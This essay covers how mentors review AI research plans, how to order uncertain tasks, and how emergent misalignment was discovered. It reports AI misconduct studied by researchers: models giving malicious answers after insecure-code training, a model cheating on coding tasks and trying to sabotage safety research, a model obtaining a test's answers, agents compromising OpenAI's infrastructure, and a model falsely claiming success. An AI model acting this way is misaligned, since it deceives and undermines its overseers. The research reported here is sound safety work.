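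These results support asking a reviewer about one kind of flaw at a time. However, the models received only true hints. A mentor or AI model who checks a sound plan for all eight kinds of flaw will be looking for flaws that aren't there, and the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms that would cause.

Human reviewers may make the same mistakes, but this is an inference, because Ebadian and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the benchmark. There is a hint of it in their validation data, where the validator first chose the flawed design in 46 of the 166 pairs with a valid flaw, even though the page highlighted every difference in the text. Ebadian and colleagues warn against reading these first choices as a human score, because the sample was unusually hard and the choice was mainly meant to get validators thinking about the designs.

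Mentors may also miss these flaws for ordinary reasons. Careful mentees tend to write detailed plans, so mentors learn to trust detail. Most standard practices are fine, and mentors may not have time to question each one, so they tend to accept them. Both habits fail when the standard practice or the added detail is itself the flaw.

Research on journals shows that people's judgements of method can be unreliable, though it doesn't test these errors. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts a 1982 study in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published articles to the psychology journals that had printed them, replacing prestigious affiliations with invented, low-status ones. Nine went through review unrecognised, and eight of those were rejected, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". The paper argues for an alternative to journals, so its account of peer review may be biased.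 The study also can't show whether the affiliations swayed the second reviewers or the first reviewers had missed real problems.

As a precaution, the mentor can read what the mentee will do before reading why. If the plan gives a baseline fewer training examples "to keep the comparison fair", the mentor should decide whether this helps or harms the baseline before considering the stated reason.

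### AI models as reviewers and mentors

A mentee usually has one plan and no unflawed version to compare it with. To imitate this, Ebadian and colleagues asked models to score each proposal separately from 0 to 100. Opus 5 gave the original a higher score than the tampered version in 68.8% of pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 67.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Every model was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate than when it compared the two proposals directly. Giving the models a marking scheme written for each experiment did not close the gap.

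*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single proposals with no planted flaws. Its 1,099 proposals came from papers submitted to a machine learning conference, with the results removed, and were labelled sound or weak according to the conference reviewers' scores. Twelve models approved 74.0% of the weak proposals on average. The reviewers had seen the full papers, so some weaknesses may not have been visible in the plan. But when other researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, the models still approved 64.8% of those the researchers considered weak.

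Stricter instructions mostly led the models to reject sound proposals instead of approving weak ones. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, the models approved only 19.9% of the weak proposals but rejected 63.8% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. Opus 4.6 did better, rejecting 72% of the weak proposals and approving 66% of the sound ones.

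With the ordinary instructions, the models approved 91.8% of sound proposals. If half of a mentee's plans are weak, an approval lowers the chance that a given plan is weak from 50% to only about 45%, while a rejection raises it to about 76%. An approval from models like these is therefore very weak evidence that a plan is sound. Their specific objections are more useful, because the mentee can check them against the plan. Newer models may be better, but they would need to be tested on plans whose flaws are already known.

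A plan is easier to review if it commits to something definite. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) required every AI-written proposal to state the observation that would prove it wrong. Judges then compared proposals from four models, seeing each pair in both orders, and the ranking of the models was the same in all 10,000 random resamplings of the data. The differences between models came mainly from the quality of the proposed tests and measures, not from fluent writing. These results don't show that the top proposals would have led to better research.

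Some systems go further and are designed to act as the mentor. *METIS* (Kumar, Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an AI assistant meant to take undergraduates from a first idea to a publishable paper. The assistant identifies which of six stages the student has reached, searches the literature and a collection of research advice, and can check a plan's measures, baselines and ablations. It stores the student's constraints between sessions. Each reply includes a short intuition for the advice and a section on why the advice is principled.

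Three AI judges compared METIS's answers to 90 invented student questions with those of two general models from 2025. They preferred METIS to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 71% of comparisons and to GPT-5 in 54%, a lead that Kumar and colleagues regard as only suggestive. The advantage was modest at the idea stage and largest once there was a draft paper, so METIS showed its clearest benefit after the stage when a plan would be reviewed.

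Fifty people who tried METIS rated its helpfulness at 4.22 out of 5 on average, and 90% said they would use it again. Kumar and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure whether students learned anything or whether their experiments had fewer flaws. AI judges may also share the preference for specific, confident detail that Ebadian and colleagues found. Human judges would not necessarily be better, since *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) found that people were inconsistent and biased when rating the quality of reviews. A better test would be to plant known flaws in students' plans and count how many the students catch on their own after using METIS for a few weeks.

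### Flaws that appear only in the data

Suppose a mentee tests whether a model will sabotage a programming task. The scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools, fails to save the model's changes and gives no error message, so the model seems never to sabotage anything. The written plan could be flawless, and neither the mentor nor an AI reviewer would find the problem by reading it.

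Refusals cause similar trouble, including in *Tampered ML*, where Claude Fable 5 declined to answer some questions. It scored 73.5% with refusals counted as errors, which is below Opus 5, and 79.6% with refusals excluded, which is above it. Neither method is always right, because a refusal is no use to a mentee but doesn't mean the model missed the flaw.

Automatic grading can also go wrong. Stanford AI Lab researchers give the example of a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". Occasionally, the model recognises the test and obtains the test's answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where this happened on a web-search test.

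The mentor can make these problems easier to see but can't rule them out in advance. The plan should have the mentee count refusals, crashes, cut-off answers and wrong answers separately, and decide before the run how each will affect the score. A few quick checks on real outputs will then catch many of the problems.

Other weaknesses only appear when a method is used outside the setting where it was developed. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine copies of Claude worked on an alignment problem for five days and reached a near-perfect score, well ahead of human researchers. When Anthropic applied the winning method to its own production model, it found no statistically significant improvement. A reviewer could have asked whether the method would carry over, but finding out required a run on the larger model. Ebadian and colleagues make a similar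 point about their own benchmark. Some choices between two designs can't be settled on paper, and the only way to find out which is better may be to build both and compare them.

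## Choosing the first test: Steinhardt's rule for ordering uncertain tasks

Reading a plan can't settle every doubt about it, so the mentee eventually has to run a test. Most plans have several parts that could go first. The mentee with the sycophancy plan meant to spend the first week preparing conversations, but could have started with an hour of prompting or a small training run.

*Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (Steinhardt, 2018) offers a rule for this choice. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, used to do the easy parts of a project first, as a warm-up. He would then find a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to scrap the whole plan. For example, he would spend a while giving an algorithm the right statistical properties, then realise that it wasn't flexible enough for realistic uses. Most of the easy work was lost because it didn't fit the new plan.

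Starting with the hardest part is better, but "hard" can mean likely to fail or slow to finish. A plan might include a long but safe calculation of a familiar kind and a short, risky step that nobody on the project has tried before. Steinhardt would do the short step first, because if it fails, the team finds out quickly and can skip the long calculation. His general rule is to start with whatever is most informative per unit of time.

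Steinhardt made little progress for over a year before working this way, and afterwards finished a project every four months on average. He says other changes also helped, so this is weak evidence for the rule, though the mathematics behind it is easier to check.

### Two tasks that must both succeed

Suppose a project needs both task A and task B, and the mentee stops at the first failure. Task A takes time T_A and succeeds with probability p_A, and likewise for B. If a failure shows only at the end of a task, doing A first takes on average

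T_A + p_A × T_B

because the mentee starts B only if A succeeds. Doing B first takes T_B + p_B × T_A. Comparing the two, A should go first when

(1 − p_A)/T_A > (1 − p_B)/T_B

In words, the mentee starts with the task that has the higher chance of failure per minute spent.

Steinhardt's example has an easy task with a 90% chance of success in 30 minutes and a hard one with a 40% chance in 4 hours. Doing the easy task first takes 30 + 0.9 × 240 = 246 minutes on average, and doing the hard task first takes 240 + 0.4 × 30 = 252. The easy task should therefore go first, though this saves only six minutes on average. The hard task should go first if it takes less than three hours, or if the easy task's chance of success is above 92.5%.

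This assumes that the mentee learns nothing until a task is over, which fits a training run with a single test at the end. Someone writing code may hit the obstacle at any moment. Steinhardt's second version assumes that failure strikes at a constant rate λ for as long as the task is running. The chance of finishing a task of length T is then

p = e^(−λT), so λ = −ln(p)/T

The first derivation still works if T is the average time the mentee spends on a task before finishing or failing. With a constant rate, that average is (1 − p)/λ. Substituting this for T in the first ratio gives λ, so the mentee should start with the task with the higher λ.

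| Task | Chance of success | Time | (1 − p)/T, per minute | −ln(p)/T, per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 30 min | 0.0033 | 0.0035 |
| Hard | 40% | 240 min | 0.0025 | 0.0038 |

The second version reverses the order because a task that is likely to fail will probably do so well before its four hours are up. The reversal hardly matters, though, since under the constant-rate assumption the project takes about 169 minutes on average with the hard task first and 170 with the easy one first. Steinhardt thinks both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong in practice.

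### How good the estimates have to be

Steinhardt calls his numbers "completely made up" and sorts real tasks into rough probability bands. His time estimates are more accurate, with an average error of about 30% after practice. He recommends splitting work into pieces of 20 minutes to 2 hours and keeping a daily log of estimated and actual times, which he thinks improves estimates within a few weeks. In *Managing risks in research*, an industry researcher with a list of about 50 worries about one project says it is basically impossible to rank them accurately at the start. The piece recommends beginning with coarse categories and revising them.

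Rough estimates are often enough to choose the right order. When failure shows only at the end of a task, the wrong order adds T_A × T_B × (the difference between the two ratios) to the expected time. In the example above, that is six minutes. Steinhardt also compares a 12-hour task that has a 90% chance of success with a 2-hour task that has a 65% chance. Doing the short task first takes 9.8 hours on average, and doing it second takes 13.8. The ratios differ by a factor of 21, so even very poor estimates would give the right order.

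A consistent bias is more worrying. In the Baba Is You exercise, researchers assigned about 70% probability to assumptions that turned out to be false. If a task's true chance of success is 30%, an estimate of 70% makes testing it seem less than half as urgent as it is. A mentor can ask for p and T for each part of the plan and focus on the high values of p.

### More than two tasks

Steinhardt considers the first ratio impractical for more than two tasks because K tasks have K! possible orders, or about 3.6 million for ten tasks. He suggests sorting by λ instead. But sorting by the first ratio also works, as long as the tasks are independent and can go in any order.

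This works because swapping two neighbouring tasks, i and j, changes only the expected time spent on that pair. The swap doesn't affect earlier tasks, and the mentee reaches later ones only if both i and j succeed, which has probability p_i × p_j in either order. The two-task rule therefore decides which of the pair should go first. Repeated swaps that follow this rule turn any order into the sorted one without ever increasing the expected time, so the mentee only has to calculate ten ratios and sort the tasks by them.

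Engineers have long known this result. Rostami, Creemers and colleagues (2018) give the swapping argument in *Sequential testing of n-out-of-n systems* for machines that work only if every component works, such as a missile radar set. They sort tests by cost divided by chance of failure, lowest first, which is the same rule with the ratio inverted. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) also covers the opposite case, in which one success is enough. A mentee who has four possible ways to make a model flatter users and needs only one to work should start with the highest p/T.

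Sorting can fail when some tasks have to wait for others. Rostami and colleagues give an example with four tests:

| Test | Cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 90% |
| 2 | 8 | 50% |
| 3 | 40 | 90% |
| 4 (only after test 1) | 1 | 10% |

If you always take the available test with the best ratio, you start with test 2, and the expected time is 12.75 units. The best order takes 8.42 units on average. It starts with test 1, which looks like a poor choice but has to be done before the short test that will probably fail. Finding the best order is computationally hard for long lists in which some tests must come before others, but a computer can check every order of a mentee's six or seven tasks.

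Dependent results are a bigger problem. Two tasks may both require the model to detect when a user is wrong. If one succeeds, the other is less likely to fail and should move down the list. Ünlüyurt reports that the ordering problem is computationally hard in this case too, and a mentee would rarely know the joint probabilities anyway. Sometimes the mentee can't test the parts separately. Steinhardt imagines three steps with ten options each. If the mentee can test each step alone, there are 30 options to try, but if an experiment works only when all three are right, there are 1,000 combinations.

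### De-risking, ceilings and baselines

Steinhardt expects sorting to make research two or three times as efficient. He expects de-risking, which means checking with little effort whether a task is feasible, to help much more. He gives no data for either estimate. His basic pattern is to de-risk every part of a project as far as possible before carrying it out.

In one of his examples, a project needs a large dataset, which is slow to prepare, and a model trained on it. Before preparing the full dataset, the researcher can download a few thousand examples, read some of them and calculate simple statistics. Suppose the full preparation takes 30 hours and has a 20% chance of failing because the data is unsuitable. If an hour with the sample would reveal three-quarters of those failures, that hour has a 15% chance of stopping the project, compared with 0.7% for an average hour of preparation.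 The sample may also be enough for a small training run, which would let the researcher test the training code before the full dataset is ready.

A ceiling is an upper limit on how well a system could perform. Suppose a mentee wants to catch false statements in a model's answers. One component picks out factual claims, another searches for a relevant document, and a third checks whether the document contradicts the claim. The search component is tedious to build, so the prototype uses a "cheating" version that receives the right document from the test set's answer key. If the prototype catches 70% of the false statements, better search alone is unlikely to take the finished system much above 70%.

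A baseline is a simple or ready-made method that shows what the mentee can already achieve. Here it might be asking a model directly whether each statement is true. If that catches 66%, weeks of work on the search component can add only about four points. In Google DeepMind's harmful-intent test, the linear probe similarly left little room for improvement.

Steinhardt warns against cheating on the component that causes most of the doubt. If nobody knows whether the right documents can be found, the mentee should build the search component and cheat on the other two. The mentee can't report the prototype's score as a finding in the paper, because the prototype uses the correct answers.

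A slow but simple method can serve the same purpose. A mentee who plans to train a small, cheap classifier to monitor an AI agent could first have a large, expensive model read every transcript. If the large model can't spot the bad behaviour, the classifier probably isn't worth training. If it can, the mentee can later compare its results with the classifier's to find bugs in the classifier.

### Quick sanity checks and the Tower of Hanoi

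Some first tests take only minutes. *My most common advice for junior researchers*, by Lawrence Chan (LawrenceC), formerly of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, is about such checks. Suppose a mentee believes weaker models fail at secret tasks because they mention the task in their output. The mentee can count phrases such as "hidden task" and see whether an observer catches the models more often when those phrases appear.

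Another quick check is to try an idea on a tiny invented case. When LawrenceC taught an introductory AI course, working through a search algorithm on a four-node graph would have caught perhaps half of the bugs students brought to office hours. Someone proposing a new distance measure can use a few points to check whether the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. The two generally differ for KL divergence, a common way of comparing probability distributions.

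These checks can grow into large projects. LawrenceC describes starting a five-minute look and, three hours later, building a large system that uses AI to classify every conceivable variable. Even spending half an hour having a model score every output is probably premature if a simple word search would find most of the problems. A mentor can suggest a time limit before the mentee starts.

The zero scores behind LawrenceC's Tower of Hanoi example, in which Claude Opus 4 declined to write out the moves, came from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple study of models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers used four puzzles and analysed 25 attempts per model at each size. A Tower of Hanoi attempt counted as correct only if every move was legal and all the disks reached the right peg. Accuracy collapsed at around eight disks. As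 the puzzles got harder still, the models wrote less reasoning, which the researchers interpreted as a fundamental limit on how well such models can reason.

*Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025) describes how LawrenceC reran the puzzle and read the outputs. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that listing the moves would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong answer without working through it, which explains why the reasoning got shorter. Another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river in a boat that holds three, has no solution for six or more pairs. A short search program could have shown this before any model attempted it.

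Refusal doesn't explain all the failures, however. Shojaee and colleagues replied that models already failed at seven or eight disks, fewer than when LawrenceC saw Sonnet give up. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so it never had to write a long answer. It still struggled at around eight disks, though it solved river crossings with 100 pairs once the boat was large enough.

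Small random slips are another likely cause. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently, would solve the eight-disk puzzle in 8% of attempts and the ten-disk puzzle in about one in 29,000. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on a different task, with the algorithm provided, and on the Tower of Hanoi, with the disks relabelled at random to rule out memorised solutions. In both cases, accuracy fell as it would if errors accumulated.

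In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) then gave each move to a separate model call. Their system threw out answers with warning signs such as bad formatting, and collected answers until one led by a set number of votes. It completed more than a million moves, enough for twenty disks, without a mistake. By their formula, if a model is right 99% of the time and there is only one plausible wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million. The earlier zeros therefore showed the limits of a set-up in which a single model had to write out the whole solution.

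A score of zero doesn't show what caused it, but the transcript can. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes a transcript of a small model, Qwen3-4B, trying to solve a seven-disk puzzle. It made legal moves until move 23, when it put a disk on top of a smaller one, and later reported that it had solved the puzzle. Unlike Opus 4, Qwen3-4B attempted the task and failed.

| Cause of a zero score | What the mentee would find | Useful next test |
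|---|---|---|
| The model declined | A correct algorithm but no serious attempt at the moves | Ask for a few moves at a time |
| The model slipped | Legal moves up to a particular error | Measure the error rate per move |
| The answer was too long | A list of moves that breaks off | Use a smaller puzzle or a higher limit |
| The puzzle was impossible | No correct answer from any model at that size | Search for a solution with a program |

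### What a failed first test rules out

Steinhardt argues that "I tried X and it didn't work" is usually too broad a conclusion to draw from a failed experiment, because the researcher may have tried only 0.1% of the possible ways to implement X. Steinhardt is therefore less keen than most people on publishing negative results, unless they come with an explanation of the failure.

Suppose an idea has a 40% chance of being workable, as in the earlier example where continuing made sense above 29%. If a quick first implementation of a workable idea succeeds only 30% of the time, and an unworkable idea always fails, a failure lowers the chance from 40% to 32%, so the mentee should still continue. If the mentee makes the test so favourable that a workable idea would pass 90% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to 6%. Cheating components, the best available model and hand-picked examples can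 all make the test more favourable. A pass is then weaker evidence, because it may depend on the extra help, and the mentee has to remove that help before claiming that the method works.

Knowing why an approach failed can be more useful than knowing that it failed. Steinhardt once spent months on different approaches before noticing that they were all failing for the same reason, though he had the data to see this after a couple of weeks. He now tries early on to show that an idea can't work, and wants a solid argument before he rules it out. Pessimism is a good reason to look for such an argument, but if he doesn't find one, he often becomes more optimistic.

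A researcher can also spend too long looking for reasons. In *Common advice #3*, LawrenceC suggests asking "why" one more time than they normally would. That usually means two levels of explanation for a blog post and three for the central idea of a paper that the researcher hopes to build on.

In the sycophancy plan, the mentee might train a model on 100 conversations as a first test and find that it flatters users as much as before. The next step is to check whether the model corrects users in the conversations it was trained on. If it doesn't, the training didn't work, perhaps because of a bad setting or too few examples, and the idea remains untested. If it corrects users there but still flatters them on new topics, the result is evidence against the plan, although more varied conversations might help.

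## Running early instead of planning: two mentors' advice and the discovery of emergent misalignment

Steinhardt's ordering rule requires a list of tasks, each with a time and a chance of success. Early in a project, a mentee often has no such list, and writing one can take longer than trying the first idea. Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda both want junior researchers to start running experiments early, though for somewhat different reasons. The discovery of emergent misalignment, one of the best-known findings in alignment research, also began with a quick check outside the original plan.

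### Perez's criteria for mentees

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez lists what his strongest collaborators tend to do and gives each item a rough weight.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Implementing ideas and running experiments quickly | 45% |
| Getting things to work | 25% |
| Day-to-day direction, including the choice of experiments and measures | 10% |
| High-level direction | 10% |
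| Communicating clearly | 5% |
| Other, such as being a good teammate | 5% |

Perez groups the top two rows as "getting ideas to work quickly", which makes up 70% of the total. In his example of doing really well, he and the mentee decide to try an idea one day, and the mentee tells him the next day whether it worked. The mentee should also have so many results that a weekly meeting of 30 or even 60 minutes feels too short. Better still, the mentee sometimes tries a promising idea without asking and brings him a working prototype.

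Perez makes exceptions for experiments that need a lot of code, and for those that run for more than about 18 hours and can't be shortened. He would usually try to shorten a long run first, and suggests saving time with a smaller model, shorter prompts, or a test set of 1,000 or even 300 examples. If a run takes no more than about 16 hours, the mentee can start it in the evening, read the result in the morning and build the next one during the day.

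The savings from a smaller test set may not be worth the loss of precision. With 300 conversations per copy of the model, the sycophancy test has a margin of error of about ±8 points, too wide to detect the 5-point drop the mentee is looking for.

Perez puts more weight on execution for junior people partly because he has often scoped the project himself, so the weights leave more room for plan review than they seem to. His example also starts with a short plan review, a conversation in which two people decide that an idea is worth trying. He limits the criteria to his own kind of work, which is highly experimental research on language models outside interpretability. His advice is an argument against long reviews of experiments that take a day, and is much less relevant to whether a mentee should choose a direction alone.

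### Nanda's four stages

Nanda divides research into four stages in *How I think about my research process*. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. The goal of exploration is to gain information, and the goal of understanding is to become convinced that a key hypothesis is true or false. The goal of distillation is to turn the findings into something concise and rigorous that other people can use.

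He thinks junior researchers often try to form clear hypotheses too early because they don't see exploration as a stage in its own right. In his experience, working out what is happening and what the plan should be can take more than half of a project. He tells beginners who are exploring that they don't need a plan, as long as they are learning. At that point, he says, the true explanation is most likely one they haven't thought of.

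This is a serious problem for Platt's method of listing explanations and ruling them out. Suppose a mentee lists three explanations and gives each a 10% chance, leaving 70% for something not on the list. An experiment that rules out two of them, but none of the unlisted ones, raises the third from 10% to only 12.5%. The mentee might learn more from an afternoon of reading the model's outputs.

Nanda still sets rules for exploring without a plan. He advises changing approach after two hours without learning anything, and considering a different problem after two or three dead ends. Before any experiment that takes more than 30 minutes, he wants the researcher to stop and look for a faster way to get the same information, a small plan review that mentees can do by themselves.

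He recommends that beginners spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects lasting one to five days each, with at least an hour afterwards to work out what went wrong. He wants them to start with the skills that give the quickest feedback, such as getting code to run. A demanding plan review first tests skills with slower feedback, such as recognising a bad idea without trying it, although a mentor who has those skills can make up for a beginner's lack of them.

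Nanda's advice changes once there is a hypothesis to test. He suggests spending five minutes listing ways it could be false, then designing experiments to tell those possibilities apart. He considers written plans most useful in this stage and in distillation. He normally wouldn't spend more than a few hours on one, except when a mentor gives good feedback, because a plan is a great way to get the mentor's advice. So he and a mentor who insists on reviewing plans disagree mostly about when the review should happen.

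### What the researchers were testing

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI reported emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned in narrow training spreads to unrelated situations. Betley calls it a "totally accidental finding" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025).

Betley's team had been studying whether models can describe habits they acquired in training. In a reply that thezvi reproduces in *On Emergent Misalignment*, Betley explains that the team originally trained models on insecure code to see whether the models would know, and say, that they wrote unsafe code.

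Quanta Magazine reports that the team first trained models on examples of risky choices, such as preferring a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $50. The data never used words like "risk", but a model trained on it described itself as "bold" and "risk-seeking". The team then trained a model on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security vulnerability and no warning about it. When the researchers asked this model to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, it answered 15. It rated its own alignment at 40.

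The low alignment score was odd, because the training data contained only code. But these models had described themselves fairly accurately so far, so the team decided to check whether this description was true as well.

In the first check, suggested by Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist married to Betley, the model refused to give a recipe for napalm. The researchers then asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored or what the model thought about AI and humans. Some of the answers recommended taking expired medication or enslaving humanity. If the team had planned to measure misalignment only by compliance with dangerous requests, it might have recorded a null result and stopped.

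The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the insecure-code training almost never did. Ten independent answers would include at least one misaligned answer 89% of the time at the 20% rate and 46% of the time at the 5.9% rate. At the lower rate, fifty independent answers would include at least one 95% of the time. The 10 to 100 chat messages Perez recommends as a first step would therefore probably have been enough to notice the effect.

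But his advice to use a smaller model might have hidden it. GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked it for code. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans suggests that weaker models may not fully grasp why it is malicious to give an inexperienced user code with a hidden vulnerability. Other researchers later produced emergent misalignment in weaker models with different data, such as bad medical advice. A mentee who had tried only insecure code on a small model could easily have dropped the idea.

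### Control conditions added afterwards

Once the team had a hypothesis, it needed the kind of experiment that Nanda wants in the understanding stage. The models' answers could have had fairly mundane explanations, so the researchers trained more models to test them.

| Condition | Result | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of data with the vulnerabilities removed | No misalignment | Any extra training on code has this effect |
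| The user asks for insecure code for a computer security class | Little or no misalignment | Insecure code is enough, whatever the context |
| Training to accept harmful requests (a jailbroken model) | Far fewer malicious answers to harmless questions | The model has only lost its refusals |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the prompt | Misalignment only when the trigger is present | Training has damaged the model in general |
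| Sequences of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 | Some misalignment | The effect is peculiar to code |

The security class condition is the most informative, because the assistant still writes insecure code and only the reason for it changes. The result suggests that the misalignment depends on what the behaviour implies about the assistant. Evans mentions a complication that the team calls conditional misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites later work on models that pass standard tests but misbehave in particular contexts, so a clean result on the original questions doesn't prove that the problem is gone.

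A good mentor reviewing a plan to test whether insecure code makes models misaligned would have asked for the secure-code control at once. But the actual plan was about self-description, and nobody had yet proposed testing for misalignment, so a mentor couldn't have asked for that control.

The self-rating that led to this discovery has since been studied in a planned experiment. In *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 models on incorrect trivia answers or insecure code to make them misaligned, then realigned them with correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' outputs were and how harmful the models rated themselves.

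Evans acknowledges that the original set-up was contrived, but he describes later work at Anthropic that made the problem, first found through an unplanned check, a practical concern for developers. In that work, a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during training close to what the company normally uses. The model also became broadly misaligned, and even tried to sabotage safety research when researchers used it on a real codebase.

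### The survey of researchers

Before publishing, the team asked researchers who didn't know the results to judge how surprising each finding on a long list would be. The list mixed the real findings with other plausible ones. According to Evans, whose posts thezvi quotes, the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

Mixing real and invented findings was a good precaution, since respondents couldn't tell which ones the team wanted them to react to. It was also important to run the survey before publication, because many people online later said the result was obvious, and without the survey it would have been hard to tell foresight from hindsight. One commenter said he had predicted the result, but he had predicted only that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably.

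Evans calls it a "little survey", and surprise is a looser measure than a stated probability. He also says he knows of no earlier theoretical argument that predicted this kind of generalisation. The survey and the lack of a known prediction are reasonable evidence that an expert panel reviewing the original plan would not have suggested looking for broad misalignment. They don't show that the panel would have prevented the discovery, because the team could still have asked its extra questions if the panel had approved the plan.

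The case is also subject to selection bias, because people retell the odd results that led to a finding and seldom count the afternoons researchers lost to the rest. The team also already had a clear question, a trained model and a reason to take the model's self-description seriously, so each additional question took only minutes.

### The 2026 follow-up

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is more predictable than it looked. They took 822 user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any harmful training, they ran the model on these prompts and on the training data, and measured the distance between the two sets of activations. They then trained the model on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and had an AI judge score its answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100.

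Prompts closer to the training data got more evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73. In the models without harmful training it was −0.07, so the harmful training accounts for nearly all of the pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations recorded before training could predict alignment scores after it.

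The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well the method works. Li and colleagues averaged evilness over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of each model that gave the strongest correlation, though many other layers showed the same trend. Their AI judge's scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.6. Distance also predicts only how the prompts rank, not how bad the answers will be, so a researcher in 2024 with the same measurements would still have needed a reason to expect any misalignment.

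Emergent misalignment was discovered by accident, but the paper still shows what a planned comparison can add. Li and colleagues complain that much of the later research reports new cases as coincidences instead of exploring them systematically. They rewrote training data from an advice format into a code format, or the reverse, while keeping the content the same, and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. A mentee who tried one dataset after another could see that medical advice causes more misalignment than insecure code without realising that the format might be the reason.

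Researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment and how common it is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping training early avoided it in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the intended task. If the Truthful AI team had trained for less time to save compute, it might have missed the effect.

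### Cost, reversibility and stage

A rough calculation shows when a plan review is worth its cost. Let R be the cost of a run, q the chance that a review would find a flaw that makes the run worthless, and c the cost of the review. Reviewing first saves time when

q × R > c

Suppose q is 30%, the mentor spends half an hour reading the plan, and the two talk for another half hour, so c is 1.5 hours of people's time. The review saves more time than it uses if the run would take more than five hours. For a week of preparing conversations, it saves 12 hours on average. For a half-hour run, it saves nine minutes on average, and the mentee may also have to wait days for the meeting.

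This leaves out the time lost by believing a flawed result. Suppose half of those flawed half-hour runs appear to succeed, and each false success leads to 20 wasted hours. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 3 hours, twice the time the review takes. But the mentor can prevent that loss by reviewing the experiment after the run, before the mentee builds on it. The mentor can then read real outputs as well as the plan, and can skip the runs that led nowhere. Some flaws also make a good idea appear to fail, so the mentee should still mention any promising idea that a quick run seemed to rule out.

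A later review works only if the mentee can repeat the run. Most small training runs are easy to repeat, but a mentee who has tuned a method on the final test set can't make that set unseen again. Once Evans and his colleagues published their results, they could no longer survey researchers who didn't know them. An experiment can also do damage outside the project. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service its researchers used for training, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. An experiment that gives an agent access to real systems needs a review beforehand, even if it takes only ten minutes to start.

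The stage of the project determines what a review can look for. During exploration, the mentor can ask how long the mentee will spend and what they hope to notice, but there may be no hypothesis to design controls for. Once the mentee has a hypothesis and wants to claim it is true, the mentor can ask about confounds, thresholds and baselines.

If the mentee wants to ask an existing model a few dozen odd questions, they should just do it, because this is quick, repeatable and exploratory. But the mentor should see the plan before the mentee spends a week on 2,000 conversations and then decides from one comparison whether the training reduces flattery, because that experiment takes much more work and tests a hypothesis.

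### When agents run the experiments

AI agents are lowering R quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing code that serves models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not explain the whole increase.

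If an agent reduces a five-hour experiment to one hour of a mentee's time, a 1.5-hour review that used to break even now saves only 18 minutes. On this simple calculation, mentors should review fewer individual runs in advance. But agents working unaided still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and someone has to notice which ones. A mentee who brings 20 results to a one-hour meeting gets three minutes for each.

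OpenAI's own data suggest that people are spending a larger share of their work choosing what to run. In its earlier *Research acceleration* report (6 September 2026), the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although the available computing power had also grown. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. If agents also take over this kind of help in fellowships, mentors will have more of their weekly hour for choosing the question.

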